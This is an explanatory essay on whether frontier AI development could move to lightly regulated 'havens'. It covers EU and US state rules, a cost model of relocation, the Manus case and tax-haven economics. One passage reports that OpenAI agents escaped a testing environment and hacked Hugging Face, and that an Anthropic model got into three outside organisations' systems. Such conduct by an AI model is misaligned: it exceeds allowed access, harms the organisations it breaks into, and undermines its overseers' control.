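# Regulatory havens for AI development and how early success draws investment to them

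## What a regulatory haven is and how the idea came to AI

A regulatory haven is a jurisdiction that attracts an activity by restricting it less than other places do. Firms that go there practise regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging where or how they do something so that weaker rules apply. In AI, the concern is mostly about frontier models, the most capable models of their time. If one state restricts building these models and another does not, a developer may move its staff, computers or money from the first, called the home state, to the second, called the host state.

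Shipping is the familiar example. A cargo ship may belong to a Greek family, carry a Filipino crew and sail only between Brazil and Spain, yet fly the flag of Liberia, where it has never docked. The law of the flag state governs most of what happens on board at sea, so the owner can choose the ship's safety and labour rules by filing papers, without changing its route. The security scholar Brian Nussbaum points out in *Offshore* (2023) that a few small countries, such as Panama and Liberia, register a disproportionate share of the world's large ships, and that owners go to them to escape safety requirements, taxes, sanctions and rules on working conditions. Much of the disagreement about AI havens is over whether a developer could also change which rules apply by filing papers, or would have to move a data centre too.

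Some definitions require intent. Envisioning's *AI Regulation Haven* (2026), a glossary entry from a technology research institute, limits the term to jurisdictions that deliberately adopt minimal AI rules to attract development and capital, and gives Argentina's 2026 proposal as an example. The wider definition, which does not require intent, is safer because a state that has never legislated on AI can attract the same developers as one that advertises for them. Such a state can become a haven without acting, if its neighbours tighten their rules.

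The word "haven" tends to blur the different things a host state can offer. A tax haven lowers the tax on profits, which a firm can often shift there on paper without moving the work. A secrecy haven hides who owns an asset or who is carrying out an activity. A regulatory haven permits an activity, or permits it on easier terms. One place may well provide all three, as ship registries often do, but they solve different problems. Low tax doesn't help a developer whose project is illegal at home. Secrecy mainly helps someone whose home state would punish the work wherever it took place. A frontier developer would struggle to get much secrecy, since large data centres are hard to hide and investors want to know what they are paying for. A government that offers tax breaks to attract data centres has not created a regulatory haven, even if the same firms come.

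### What a developer might want to leave

Restricted development is AI work that at least one major jurisdiction forbids, limits or allows only under conditions, and these rules vary widely in strictness.

The mildest rules require developers to test and report. A developer may build what it likes at home, provided it evaluates the model, publishes certain documents and tells the authorities when something goes wrong. Moving elsewhere saves it only the cost and delay of complying.

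Limits on building data centres work differently because they restrict compute, meaning the specialised chips and the buildings that hold them. In September 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced new transparency, safety and incident-reporting requirements for data centre developers and operators. *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026) described these as restrictions on building. A moratorium on new data centres, which Gizmodo mentioned in its coverage of American proposals to ban superintelligence, would go much further. Even then, a developer could build its next data centre in another state or country and keep its researchers and head office where they were, because limits on data centres do not make the research itself unlawful anywhere.

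A ban on a kind of development differs from a reporting duty because no amount of testing or paperwork makes the work lawful at home, so the developer can do it legally only in a haven. The host state's offer is then worth as much to the developer as the whole project, whereas escaping a reporting duty saves only some lawyers' fees and a few weeks of delay. People who argue about AI havens often have a ban in mind but take their examples from reporting duties.

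### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand evaluations, restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of its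 global revenue, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

These duties depend on whether a developer places a model on the European market, and hardly at all on where it is based. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, including firms in third countries. The Act is therefore extraterritorial, meaning that it binds firms for what they do outside the Union. A laboratory in Singapore that sells its model in Paris has the full set of duties, so a developer that wants European customers can't avoid them by leaving Europe. The same article excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory in Paris that only experiments and sells nothing therefore seems to have very few duties under this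 Act.

The scope of the Act's research exemption is disputed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers replied that the research exemption puts such testing outside the Act. By early December the Commission was still preparing formal investigations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report whose unnamed sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On either reading, moving a laboratory out of Europe would do little to avoid the Act. If the lawyers are right,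 most of the work done in a laboratory before release is already exempt, and if the Commission is right, the Act covers the development of models sold in Europe, wherever the laboratory is.

The binding US rules on frontier developers come from three states, California, New York and Illinois. Their laws follow the same core template, according to law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York opened registration under its RAISE Act in November, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York and Illinois laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

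Those developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which the laws define as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must also cover the risks of using a model inside the company before any customer sees it, according to a guide to the New York law from IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. Illinois goes further than the other two states. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it requires annual audits by an independent third party from 2028, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

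Under the statute in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. For that statement, developers need only provide names, addresses, major owners and three contact people. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, plus any unpaid share of the regulator's costs. Fines for breaching the main duties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and $3 million is 0.6% of the annual revenue of the smallest firm that counts as large. A developer that moved its training runs to Texas but kept serving customers in New York would still have to file, because it would still be deploying a model there.

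All four regimes impose duties to test, publish and report. No jurisdiction appears to have enacted an outright ban on a kind of frontier development, though legislators have proposed some. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported in September on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are behind the American bill. Their summary of it, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because the definition includes systems that only match human performance, the ban would cover some that many people would simply call human-level. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running.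 People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty". The bill would commit the United States to seeking agreements and export controls against superintelligence anywhere in the world, so the drafters evidently expected that the work might continue abroad after a domestic ban.

The British bill would likewise try to prevent superintelligence in the country and beyond it. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes. The strongest case for an AI haven, in which the host state is the only place where a developer can legally do its work, is therefore still hypothetical.

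### The comparison with offshore finance

In June 2023, more than two years before the European duties began to apply, Nussbaum set out an early, detailed version of the idea on the legal website Lawfare. He argued that once countries regulated AI effectively, the regulated work would move offshore as money does. An opinion piece in *Time* had suggested that enforcing a moratorium on AI might require an airstrike on a rogue data centre, and people were comparing AI with nuclear weapons and cyber-attack tools. Nussbaum, a former intelligence analyst for New York State, thought they were neglecting a better comparison, with money laundering.

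He gives the example of a firm that wants to sell election propaganda, written by a model with no safeguards, to a political party in a neighbouring country. The firm's home state forbids this, so a holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm that it licenses from a firm in Ireland. The holding company buys training data from a country with little protection for online privacy, leases a data centre in Brazil and passes the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. The business is now spread across five jurisdictions, and a regulator in any one of them sees a fairly ordinary transaction.

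Nussbaum compares AI to finance because both move at electronic speed, both have assets that are hard to find or seize across borders, both require investigators to get help from several governments at once, and both benefit from a patchwork of rules. He also argues that digital assets should be harder to regulate than ships, which are enormous and easy to track but whose owners have still built a worldwide system of regulatory arbitrage. He thinks the same problem can arise within a country. American states already compete in this way, Delaware for incorporations and South Dakota for trusts, and he sees little reason to expect state AI laws to fare better.

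The comparison fits a finished model better than the training of a frontier model. A finished model is a file that someone can copy to another continent in an afternoon, but training requires a great concentration of chips and electricity, which is much harder to move than money in a bank account. The propaganda firm is also an odd guide to what a frontier developer would do, because it is small, has no reputation to protect, and wants to escape a rule about how people use a model. Nussbaum conceded that the most effective systems of 2023 belonged to large firms with much to lose, and based his argument on the expectation that models would shrink and spread to less constrained organisations. The state laws that followed put their heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, which are the firms his argument fits least well. His example of a large company reacting to regulators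 is OpenAI temporarily cutting off ChatGPT in Italy, but OpenAI was withdrawing from a market and did not need a haven to do that.

He was gloomy about enforcement. He expected governments to deputise big technology companies, much as they make banks watch for money laundering, and to set up cross-border task forces, while journalists and whistleblowers exposed the worst abuses. But he conceded that this "may not work very well", because wealthy firms can hire many lawyers, states compete for their business, and rules change more slowly than technology. These reasons come from the record of financial crime. In 2023 there was no case of AI offshoring to test them against, so his doubt is best read as a forecast by analogy.

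Later writers have extended the idea from the misuse of AI to its development. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published in March 2026, Tshilidzi Marwala compares AI developers to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax. He writes that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move their work to a place with fewer restrictions, and that avoiding safety rules could then become a competitive edge. Envisioning's entry adds that the host state might not mind, because it collects the income from products used all over the world, while much of the harm happens elsewhere.

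Nussbaum and Marwala say little about how a haven would grow after the first firm arrived. A full account starts with a restriction in a home state that costs a developer enough to make leaving worth considering. The developer, or some part of its business, moves to a host state with weaker rules. It has a visible success there, which investors who had stayed away take as evidence that firms can do well in the host state. Their money pays for more data centres and brings in more firms, and the host state becomes less and less willing to tighten its rules. By then, the states that kept their restrictions are losing business and come under pressure to loosen them.

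## When it pays a developer to move

A frontier developer's legal seat, data centres, researchers, trained models and customers need not be in one country, so it can move any of these and leave the rest behind. After most such moves, the home state still has authority over part of the business. The developer therefore has to work out which part must leave for a restriction to stop applying, and whether moving that part is worth the cost.

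### What can move, and whose law still applies

The legal seat is the easiest part of a firm to move. A firm can re-register its parent company abroad for the price of some legal work, which changes its nationality, the company law that governs it and perhaps its taxes. The move has little effect on rules that depend on where the firm works or sells. OpenAI, for instance, has its headquarters in California, but its parent is a Delaware nonprofit. California could still review the company's 2025 restructuring plan. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the state's charity law covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

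Data centres are very hard to move, but a developer has a wide choice of where to build the next one, especially if it is for training. A training run processes stored data for weeks or months, with no customer waiting for an answer. The chips have to be close together and need a great deal of electricity, but the nearest user can be an ocean away. Inference, answering users' questions with a finished model, is more sensitive to distance because each question has to travel to the data centre and the answer has to travel back. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a site 10,000 kilometres away adds about a tenth of a second to each exchange. That delay is awkward in a spoken conversation but hardly noticeable if the model takes a minute to reply.

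Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) likewise treats training as far less dependent on location than inference. It lists several reasons unrelated to AI rules why an American developer might build abroad. Grid connections can take years in parts of the United States, and some counties have stopped new construction. The Gulf states offer cheap energy, easy permits and money from their sovereign wealth funds. A new data centre in Abu Dhabi is therefore poor evidence of regulatory arbitrage, even if the developer's home state has just tightened its rules.

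Building abroad also puts the developer in another state's power. Host governments may be able to compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates, as Brookings points out, and the cost of relocating makes it hard to leave if a dispute arises. The buildings may also be attacked. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East.

A state's claim over a data centre on its soil rests on the territorial principle, which gives it jurisdiction over conduct that happens within its borders or has substantial effects there (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*). Its inspectors can also visit the building, and its courts can give orders to the people who run it. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, argue that states hosting AI compute are better placed to impose their rules than states that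 don't. Regulators could, for example, require compliance checks when a developer's algorithms and data arrive at a data centre. A state that tries to govern machines in another country has more trouble enforcing its orders, and the other country may dispute its right to give them.

The home state may still have a claim, though, because international law also recognises a nationality principle, which lets a state regulate what its citizens and companies do abroad. To find out how much of the world's computing this might cover, Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, and recorded who operated each one. American companies ran 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 56% by investment. A developer that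 left the United States and rented chips abroad could easily end up renting from an American company, which the US government can regulate.

These figures are rough. The researchers estimated computing capacity from investment, stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, and could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment. They also cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run about half of the rest, the United States has some legal claim over roughly three-quarters of the total. That calculation is crude, because the two estimates measure different things and a legal claim is weaker than control. Still, it suggests that leaving American jurisdiction would be much harder than leaving American territory, even without counting the US government's influence over the supply of chips. Developers leaving almost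 any other country would have less trouble, since few countries have companies that run data centres worldwide.

A laboratory that moves abroad needs many of its researchers to move with it, and each has a family, a visa and other job offers to consider. OpenAI's memorandum with California attributes much of the company's growth to its home there, including access to "talent and ideas". Both sides had reasons to flatter the state, but the claim is plausible. A reporting duty falls on the employer, so it gives researchers no reason of their own to leave. A ban might give them one, although those who emigrated to do forbidden work would still be citizens of their home country. If Congress passed the proposed ban on superintelligence, which includes prison terms, and applied it to Americans abroad, a researcher who left to do the work might not be able to come home without risking prison.

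A developer can easily copy a trained model to another country, so states that want to keep one at home use export controls, which forbid sending certain technology abroad without permission. China's controls may cover models, algorithms, source code and training methods, according to *The Meta-Manus deal*, an analysis by a Beijing lawyer (Zhou, 2026). Export controls have to stop a transfer before it happens, because the home state can punish the sender afterwards but cannot ensure that no copy remains abroad.

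A developer's customers do not move with it, and a state with many of them can attach conditions to market access, as the EU does in its AI Act. If the developer wants to keep its home customers, moving its headquarters, computers, staff and models does not exempt it from rules on what it may sell them.

Even so, a powerful host state can sometimes soften such rules. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes how the United States partly got round European limits on sending personal data abroad by negotiating two agreements with the EU, Safe Harbor and later Privacy Shield. The agreements let American firms keep moving Europeans' data across the Atlantic, but they also brought American practice closer to European standards. A small haven is unlikely to get such terms, because the EU has much less to lose from a quarrel with it.

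### The state's reply

A developer's decision to move therefore depends on what its home state does next. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a three-step game. A government first decides whether to regulate AI. If it does, a firm chooses whether to comply or evade. If the firm evades, the government either tolerates it or increases enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A firm that finds the final terms unacceptable can still leave the market.

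The natural way to analyse such a game is to start with the last step. If the firm expects the government to tolerate its departure, it compares the cost of moving with the cost of complying and leaves if moving is cheaper. If it expects the government to extend its reach, moving looks much worse, because the firm would pay to relocate and then have to comply anyway or lose the market. A credible threat to do so at the third step can therefore keep firms at home even if the government never carries it out. Lancieri and colleagues similarly expect firms to comply when evasion would cost more or when they fear that regulators will escalate.

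Governments often have reasons to tolerate evasion. Monitoring firms abroad takes technical skill and the cooperation of other states, and the government may not want to fight with the host state or lose a popular product. Sometimes the firms have also won over the regulator. Lancieri and colleagues believe that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law.

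Extending the law abroad creates its own problem if many governments do it. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) presents the choice as a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Firms can exploit differences between states' rules if states tolerate them, but if every state insists on its own rules, a developer may have to build a separate product for each market or abandon some markets.

China took the third step with Manus, a company with Chinese founders that sells an AI agent for jobs such as coding and market research. Crellin (2026) reported in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* that the company closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and re-incorporated its parent in Singapore. The move let it avoid American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese restrictions on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. In December Meta announced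 that it would buy Manus, for a price thought to be more than $2 billion.

In March 2026 Chinese authorities reportedly barred Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving China while they reviewed the deal. Both men had been based in Singapore and had moved much of their personal wealth there, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026). On 27 April China's planning agency prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. By August the acquisition was off and Manus was to resume independent operations, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

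The agency's public statement was a single line, so any account of its reasoning is partly guesswork. Zhou thinks the regulators looked past the company's Singapore registration and focused on the Chinese roots of its technology, founders, engineers and data. On that view, a firm can move its legal seat and offices abroad and still have enough ties to its home state for that state to act.

The case supports only limited conclusions. China was protecting a technology it did not want an American company to own, whereas a state with a safety rule might be glad to see the dangerous work go elsewhere. Manus also managed to leave. China's order came about nine months after the company closed its Chinese offices, and it took away the sale to Meta, probably the largest reward the founders could have hoped for. A developer weighing a move would have to consider that its home state may do nothing at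 first and intervene once there is something valuable to block.

### A worked example

Some invented but plausible figures show how much the answer depends on the kind of restriction. Suppose a developer could save $300 million a year in compliance costs and delay by moving, or $1.5 billion over five years. Moving costs $500 million at the start and $100 million a year afterwards, for such things as higher salaries and duplicated offices, or $1 billion in all. The developer also earns $10 billion a year from customers in its home state, which might respond by shutting it out of the market. For simplicity, assume that a dollar in the fifth year is worth the same as a dollar today, and that a developer shut out of the market stays out for all five years.

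If the home market stays open, the developer gains $0.5 billion. If the market closes, it loses $50 billion of revenue. The move pays on average only if

chance of losing the market < (gain from moving − cost of moving) ÷ home revenue at stake

which here is 0.5 ÷ 50, or 1%. A developer that sees even a 2% chance of exclusion should stay and fill in the forms.

Now suppose the home state bans a project worth $20 billion to the developer, and the costs of moving are unchanged. The developer gains $19 billion by moving if its home market stays open, so the move pays until the chance of losing that market reaches 38%.

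| Over five years | Escaping a reporting duty | Escaping a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from moving | $1.5bn | $20bn |
| Cost of moving | $1bn | $1bn |
| Net gain if the home market stays open | $0.5bn | $19bn |
| Home revenue at stake | $50bn | $50bn |
| Chance of losing the market at which the move stops paying | 1% | 38% |

The thresholds depend a good deal on the assumptions. Revenue overstates the loss, since a developer that stops serving customers also stops paying for the computing they use. If it would lose only 40 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue, the thresholds rise to 2.5% and 95%. Discounting lowers the threshold for the reporting duty, because the developer pays much of the cost at once and saves the money later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that threshold falls from 1% to about 0.7%. The gap between the two cases remains under these changes, because it comes from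 the value of the project.

The first column of the example probably overstates the benefit of moving. Moving saves the full $300 million only if the duty depends on where the developer works. If the duty depends on where the developer sells, as the European one does, the developer must keep complying as long as it has customers at home. It would then spend $1 billion and save almost nothing.

The 38% in the second column also needs care, because the chance of losing the market probably differs between the two cases. A government that has banned a project as a danger to the public has much more reason to punish a developer for continuing it abroad than a government that didn't receive some paperwork. After a ban, the chance is quite possibly well above 38%. A ban makes leaving more attractive and retaliation more likely, and the calculation can't show which effect is larger without a guess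 about the particular government.

A developer with no customers in its home state loses no market by leaving, so it should move whenever the gain exceeds the cost. Bitcoin miners are close to this position because they don't depend on local customers. In AI, a new company or a laboratory that relies on investors' money instead of sales would be in the same position. Such firms have little to escape under current American state laws, which place the heaviest duties only on large companies. A ban that covered developers of every size would give them a reason to move, and the first to leave might well be small companies founded to do the banned work.

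A home state can also directly raise the cost of moving. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said that American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). He gave no details and said he had not yet told his officials. In the example, a tax of more than $500 million over five years would make moving to escape the reporting duty unprofitable, even if the home market were certain to stay open. The same tax would hardly affect the decision to move to escape the ban.

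### What other rules did to investment and location

Economists have measured how firms and investors responded to rules in other fields. The closest case to AI is probably the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared deals for young technology firms in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Relative to the American firms, the European ones had fewer deals and raised less money in each after the GDPR took effect.

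This happened even though the GDPR covers foreign firms that serve Europeans, so a start-up could not escape it by moving to Boston. Investors may have reasoned that a European start-up usually sells to Europeans first and so faces the full cost of the law at once. The study suggests that a rule can discourage investment in a place even if no existing firm leaves, so anyone who only counts departures could easily miss the effect. It doesn't show that the missing money went to America, since a relative fall in Europe could also mean that investors waited or spent less.

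Data on actual deals is better evidence of a law's effects than people's accounts of them. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes research that used 13 interviews with German data protection experts and 103 survey responses to study smaller firms. Such research mostly records how burdensome the law seemed.

Investors do not always prefer weaker rules. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023) compared the change in venture investment in parts of the United States where federal antitrust enforcement had declined with the change elsewhere. In the areas with less enforcement, investment fell by about $683,000 per start-up per year, or 27% of the average, and the number of investors in each funding round fell by 7.7%. One likely explanation is that start-ups need antitrust law to protect them from larger rivals. An AI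 haven that relaxed every rule might similarly drive off investors who wanted protection for their contracts and patents.

Research on banks supports this. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, found strong evidence that banks moved funds to countries with fewer regulations. The effect was significantly stronger when the receiving country was developed and had strong property and creditor rights.

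Building a data centre requires even more of that trust than making a loan, because the owner can't withdraw the investment at short notice. Some governments now advertise legal stability as an attraction in itself. According to *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026), Austria hopes legal stability will bring leading AI laboratories to the EU after political decisions in Washington disrupted companies such as Anthropic. Toma doubts that regulation can make up for the lack of American compute. Austria's offer is nearly the opposite of a regulatory haven's, since developers would accept more rules in exchange for greater predictability.

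In the longest-running research of this kind, economists have spent decades testing whether environmental rules push polluting industries into countries with weaker rules. Many early studies found little effect, but later studies with better methods did find one. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and compared firms that the Clean Air Act amendments affected more heavily with firms they affected less. The amendments led regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. However, the heavily regulated firms did not direct a disproportionate share of their foreign investment to developing countries, although a simple version of the haven theory predicts that they would.

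*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) examines why the effect is so hard to find. For most industries, pollution control was a small part of total costs and had no visible connection with trade. The industries that spent most on it were also the least able to move. A cement works, for example, has good reason to stay near its quarry and customers, however much it spends on filters.

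Reporting duties are a small part of a large frontier AI developer's costs, as pollution control was for most manufacturers, so they probably won't cause much work to move. But a training site is much less tied to its surroundings than a cement works, and the developer can choose a new location each time it builds. If a rule became expensive, training would be easier to move than most heavy industry was. None of these studies measured the effect of an outright ban on a product that was legal elsewhere, so they are better evidence for the first column of the table than for the second.

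### Threats to leave

AI companies have talked about leaving a jurisdiction more often than they have left one. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's AI Act, then a draft, but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company had threatened only to stop serving Europe, not to move its laboratory, which was already in California.

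OpenAI's later dispute with California was over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reports that company leaders discussed leaving the state if regulators obstructed the plan. A spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move. It makes sense that leaders discussed leaving, because about $19 billion of funding was at risk. That is close to the value of the banned project in the worked example and far more than any reporting duty costs.

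In October 2025, the attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported this as a pledge to remain in the state, but under the memorandum the company keeps the option of leaving. The promise is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law, and another clause requires OpenAI's nonprofit parent to give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of California.

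One can read the episode as a bluff or as a threat that worked. OpenAI stayed, which fits the view that it never meant to go. But it also got its restructuring, in return for conditions on safety oversight and the nonprofit's control, and nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the talk of leaving made those conditions less strict. Moving the headquarters might not have helped much, because the state had authority over the charitable assets the nonprofit held in California.

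Companies have been more willing to give up customers than to move their laboratories. Lancieri and colleagues recount that Google and Meta left China rather than comply with its censorship laws, and that Meta and Apple delayed or withheld some AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. In these cases the company stopped selling in the strict jurisdiction and kept developing where it was. A developer that moves to a haven wants to do the forbidden work there and still sell to customers in its home state, which is harder because it needs that state's permission to sell.

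Governments therefore have good reason to discount developers' threats to leave over testing and reporting rules. The same record is a poor guide to how developers would respond to a ban, because no leading developer has yet had to choose between its home market and a project that only another country would allow. The record also does not rule out a slower departure, in which a company keeps its headquarters and staff in place but builds each new training site abroad. The company could do this without threatening to leave, and its home government might not notice until most of the computing was already abroad.

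## Why a government would offer weak rules

A developer can take restricted work abroad only if another country's government allows it. A government that offers weak rules usually wants tax, fees, jobs or influence in return, and it can expect people in other countries to bear much of any harm.

### What the host gains and who bears the harm

Fees are the easiest income to collect. A government that registers foreign ships or companies charges each owner a registration fee and then an annual fee, and it needs little more than an office and a dependable court. A state that offered AI developers only a legal address could earn money the same way. Fees too small to matter much to a frontier developer could fund a good part of a very small country's budget.

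A data centre brings in more because it pays tax on its profits, pays for land and buys a very large amount of electricity from the local power company. It creates few permanent jobs for its cost, because most of the workers leave once they have built it. Hosting a lot of compute also gives a government influence, which is harder to measure. The government can ask for some of the computing capacity or a stake in the developer, and other governments have to take it into account when they negotiate over AI.

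The government also has to consider the harm the work might do. If it counts only harm to its own residents, it accepts a project whenever

gain to the host > host's share of the harm × total expected harm

As an invented example, suppose a project earns its host country $100 million a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of a disaster costing the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. If that harm fell evenly on everyone alive, Argentina, with about 0.6% of the world's people, would bear about $60 million of it, less than it would earn from the project. A country of one million people would bear little more than $1 million. The United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would bear about $400 million and should refuse the project. Real harm would not fall evenly. Noise and demand for water and power affect the area near the data centre, while misuse of a model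 would probably hurt people mostly where its users are.

This reasoning fails for the worst risks. A host country of any size would lose its whole population in a catastrophe that killed everyone, and no government would knowingly accept even a small chance of that for $100 million a year. A government that invites the most dangerous work must therefore think that the danger is exaggerated or that someone else will do the work anyway. Both beliefs are common, so the worst risks may do little to deter governments.

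### Why small states undercut large ones

Long before AI became a concern, economists worked out how a state's size affects what it gains from cutting taxes. A small state whose firms make $1 billion of taxable profit a year collects $200 million at a rate of 20%. If it cuts the rate to 5% and attracts another $9 billion of profit from abroad, it collects 5% of $10 billion, or $500 million. A large state with a tax base of $1 trillion would lose $150 billion a year from the same cut, before any new profit arrived. Attracting the same $9 billion would recover only $450 million of that loss.

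Each state needs its taxable profit to quadruple to break even. The small state would have to attract $3 billion in new profit and the large state $3 trillion, which is probably more than it could find anywhere.

Ravi Kanbur and Michael Keen gave the classic analysis in *Jeux Sans Frontières* (1993). They imagined two neighbouring countries of equal length but unequal population, whose residents live evenly spread along a line. Each resident buys one unit of a good and shops across the border if the tax saving is worth more than the trip. Each government sets the tax that raises the most revenue, given what the other charges. If δ is the cost of travelling the length of one country and θ is the small country's population divided by the large one's, the two taxes settle at

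small country: δ(1 + 2θ) ÷ 3

large country: δ(2 + θ) ÷ 3

The small country's tax is lower whenever θ is less than 1. If the small country has 10 residents, the large one has 100, and crossing a country costs $30, the small country charges $12 and the large one $21. The $9 difference brings 30 shoppers over the border, so the small country collects $12 from 40 people, or $480. It would have collected only $210 by matching its neighbour's tax. The large country collects $1,470 from its remaining 70 shoppers. It could win some of the others back with a lower tax, but it would collect less from each of the 70 who shop at home anyway.

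A government that weakens a safety rule gives up protection for its residents, while one that cuts taxes gives up revenue. A small state gives up less of either because it has fewer residents. A state with no frontier developers of its own also has no existing regulation of them to dismantle.

Large states can get around this problem by giving the better terms only to newcomers, which tax officials call ring-fencing. A large state that ring-fences a low rate keeps its ordinary revenue and can undercut other states as cheaply as a small one can. *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2006) notes that ring-fencing was among the practices the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, objected to in its 1998 campaign against harmful tax competition.

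Dharmapala and Hines also give a more general argument for becoming a haven. A small country cannot change the return that investors earn in the rest of the world. If it taxes them, they invest less there until their after-tax return matches what they could get elsewhere, and the cost falls on local people through lower wages and land prices. The country would do better to tax wages and land directly instead of mobile capital. The same argument applies to a costly safety rule if a developer can build anywhere.

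The argument assumes that the country has nothing special to offer. A country with unusually good mines can tax the mining company, because the company cannot find the same ore elsewhere. The argument is also weaker if the investor's home country collects whatever tax the host country gives up, as the global minimum tax now allows some countries to do.

Tax havens have done well on average. Dharmapala and Hines cite an estimate that their real income per person grew by 3.3% a year between 1982 and 1999, compared with 1.4% for the world. Over those 17 years, that is total growth of about 74%, compared with 27%. Low taxes cannot explain all of this growth, however, because the countries that became havens differed from others in more than their tax rates.

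### Why tax havens tend to be well governed

Any government can pass a law setting a low tax rate, yet only about 15% of countries are tax havens. Dharmapala and Hines studied what kinds of countries become havens. They used a list of 41 havens that Hines and a colleague had published in 1994, which was based on low business tax rates in 1982 and required that several authorities had identified each place as a haven. They gathered 2004 population and income figures for 227 countries and territories, and had governance scores for 209 of these, including 33 of the havens. The scores cover political accountability and stability, government effectiveness, the rule of law and the control of corruption.

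Tax havens were already known to be mostly small and rich. Dharmapala and Hines found that they were also well governed, and that almost none were badly governed. They estimated that for a typical country with fewer than a million people, moving from Brazil's level of governance to Portugal's raised the probability of being a haven from 24% to 63%, with other characteristics, such as UN membership, held constant. In the version published in 2009, the figures were 26% and 61%.

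Such a correlation could arise because haven income pays for good government. To test this, Dharmapala and Hines used the origin of each country's legal system, for example in English common law or French civil law, to isolate differences in governance that predate modern tax havens. The estimated effect of governance on haven status was at least as large with this method. But the method works only if legal origin affects haven status solely through governance, which is doubtful. English common law may attract offshore business directly, because it provides for trusts and is familiar to lawyers in London and New York.

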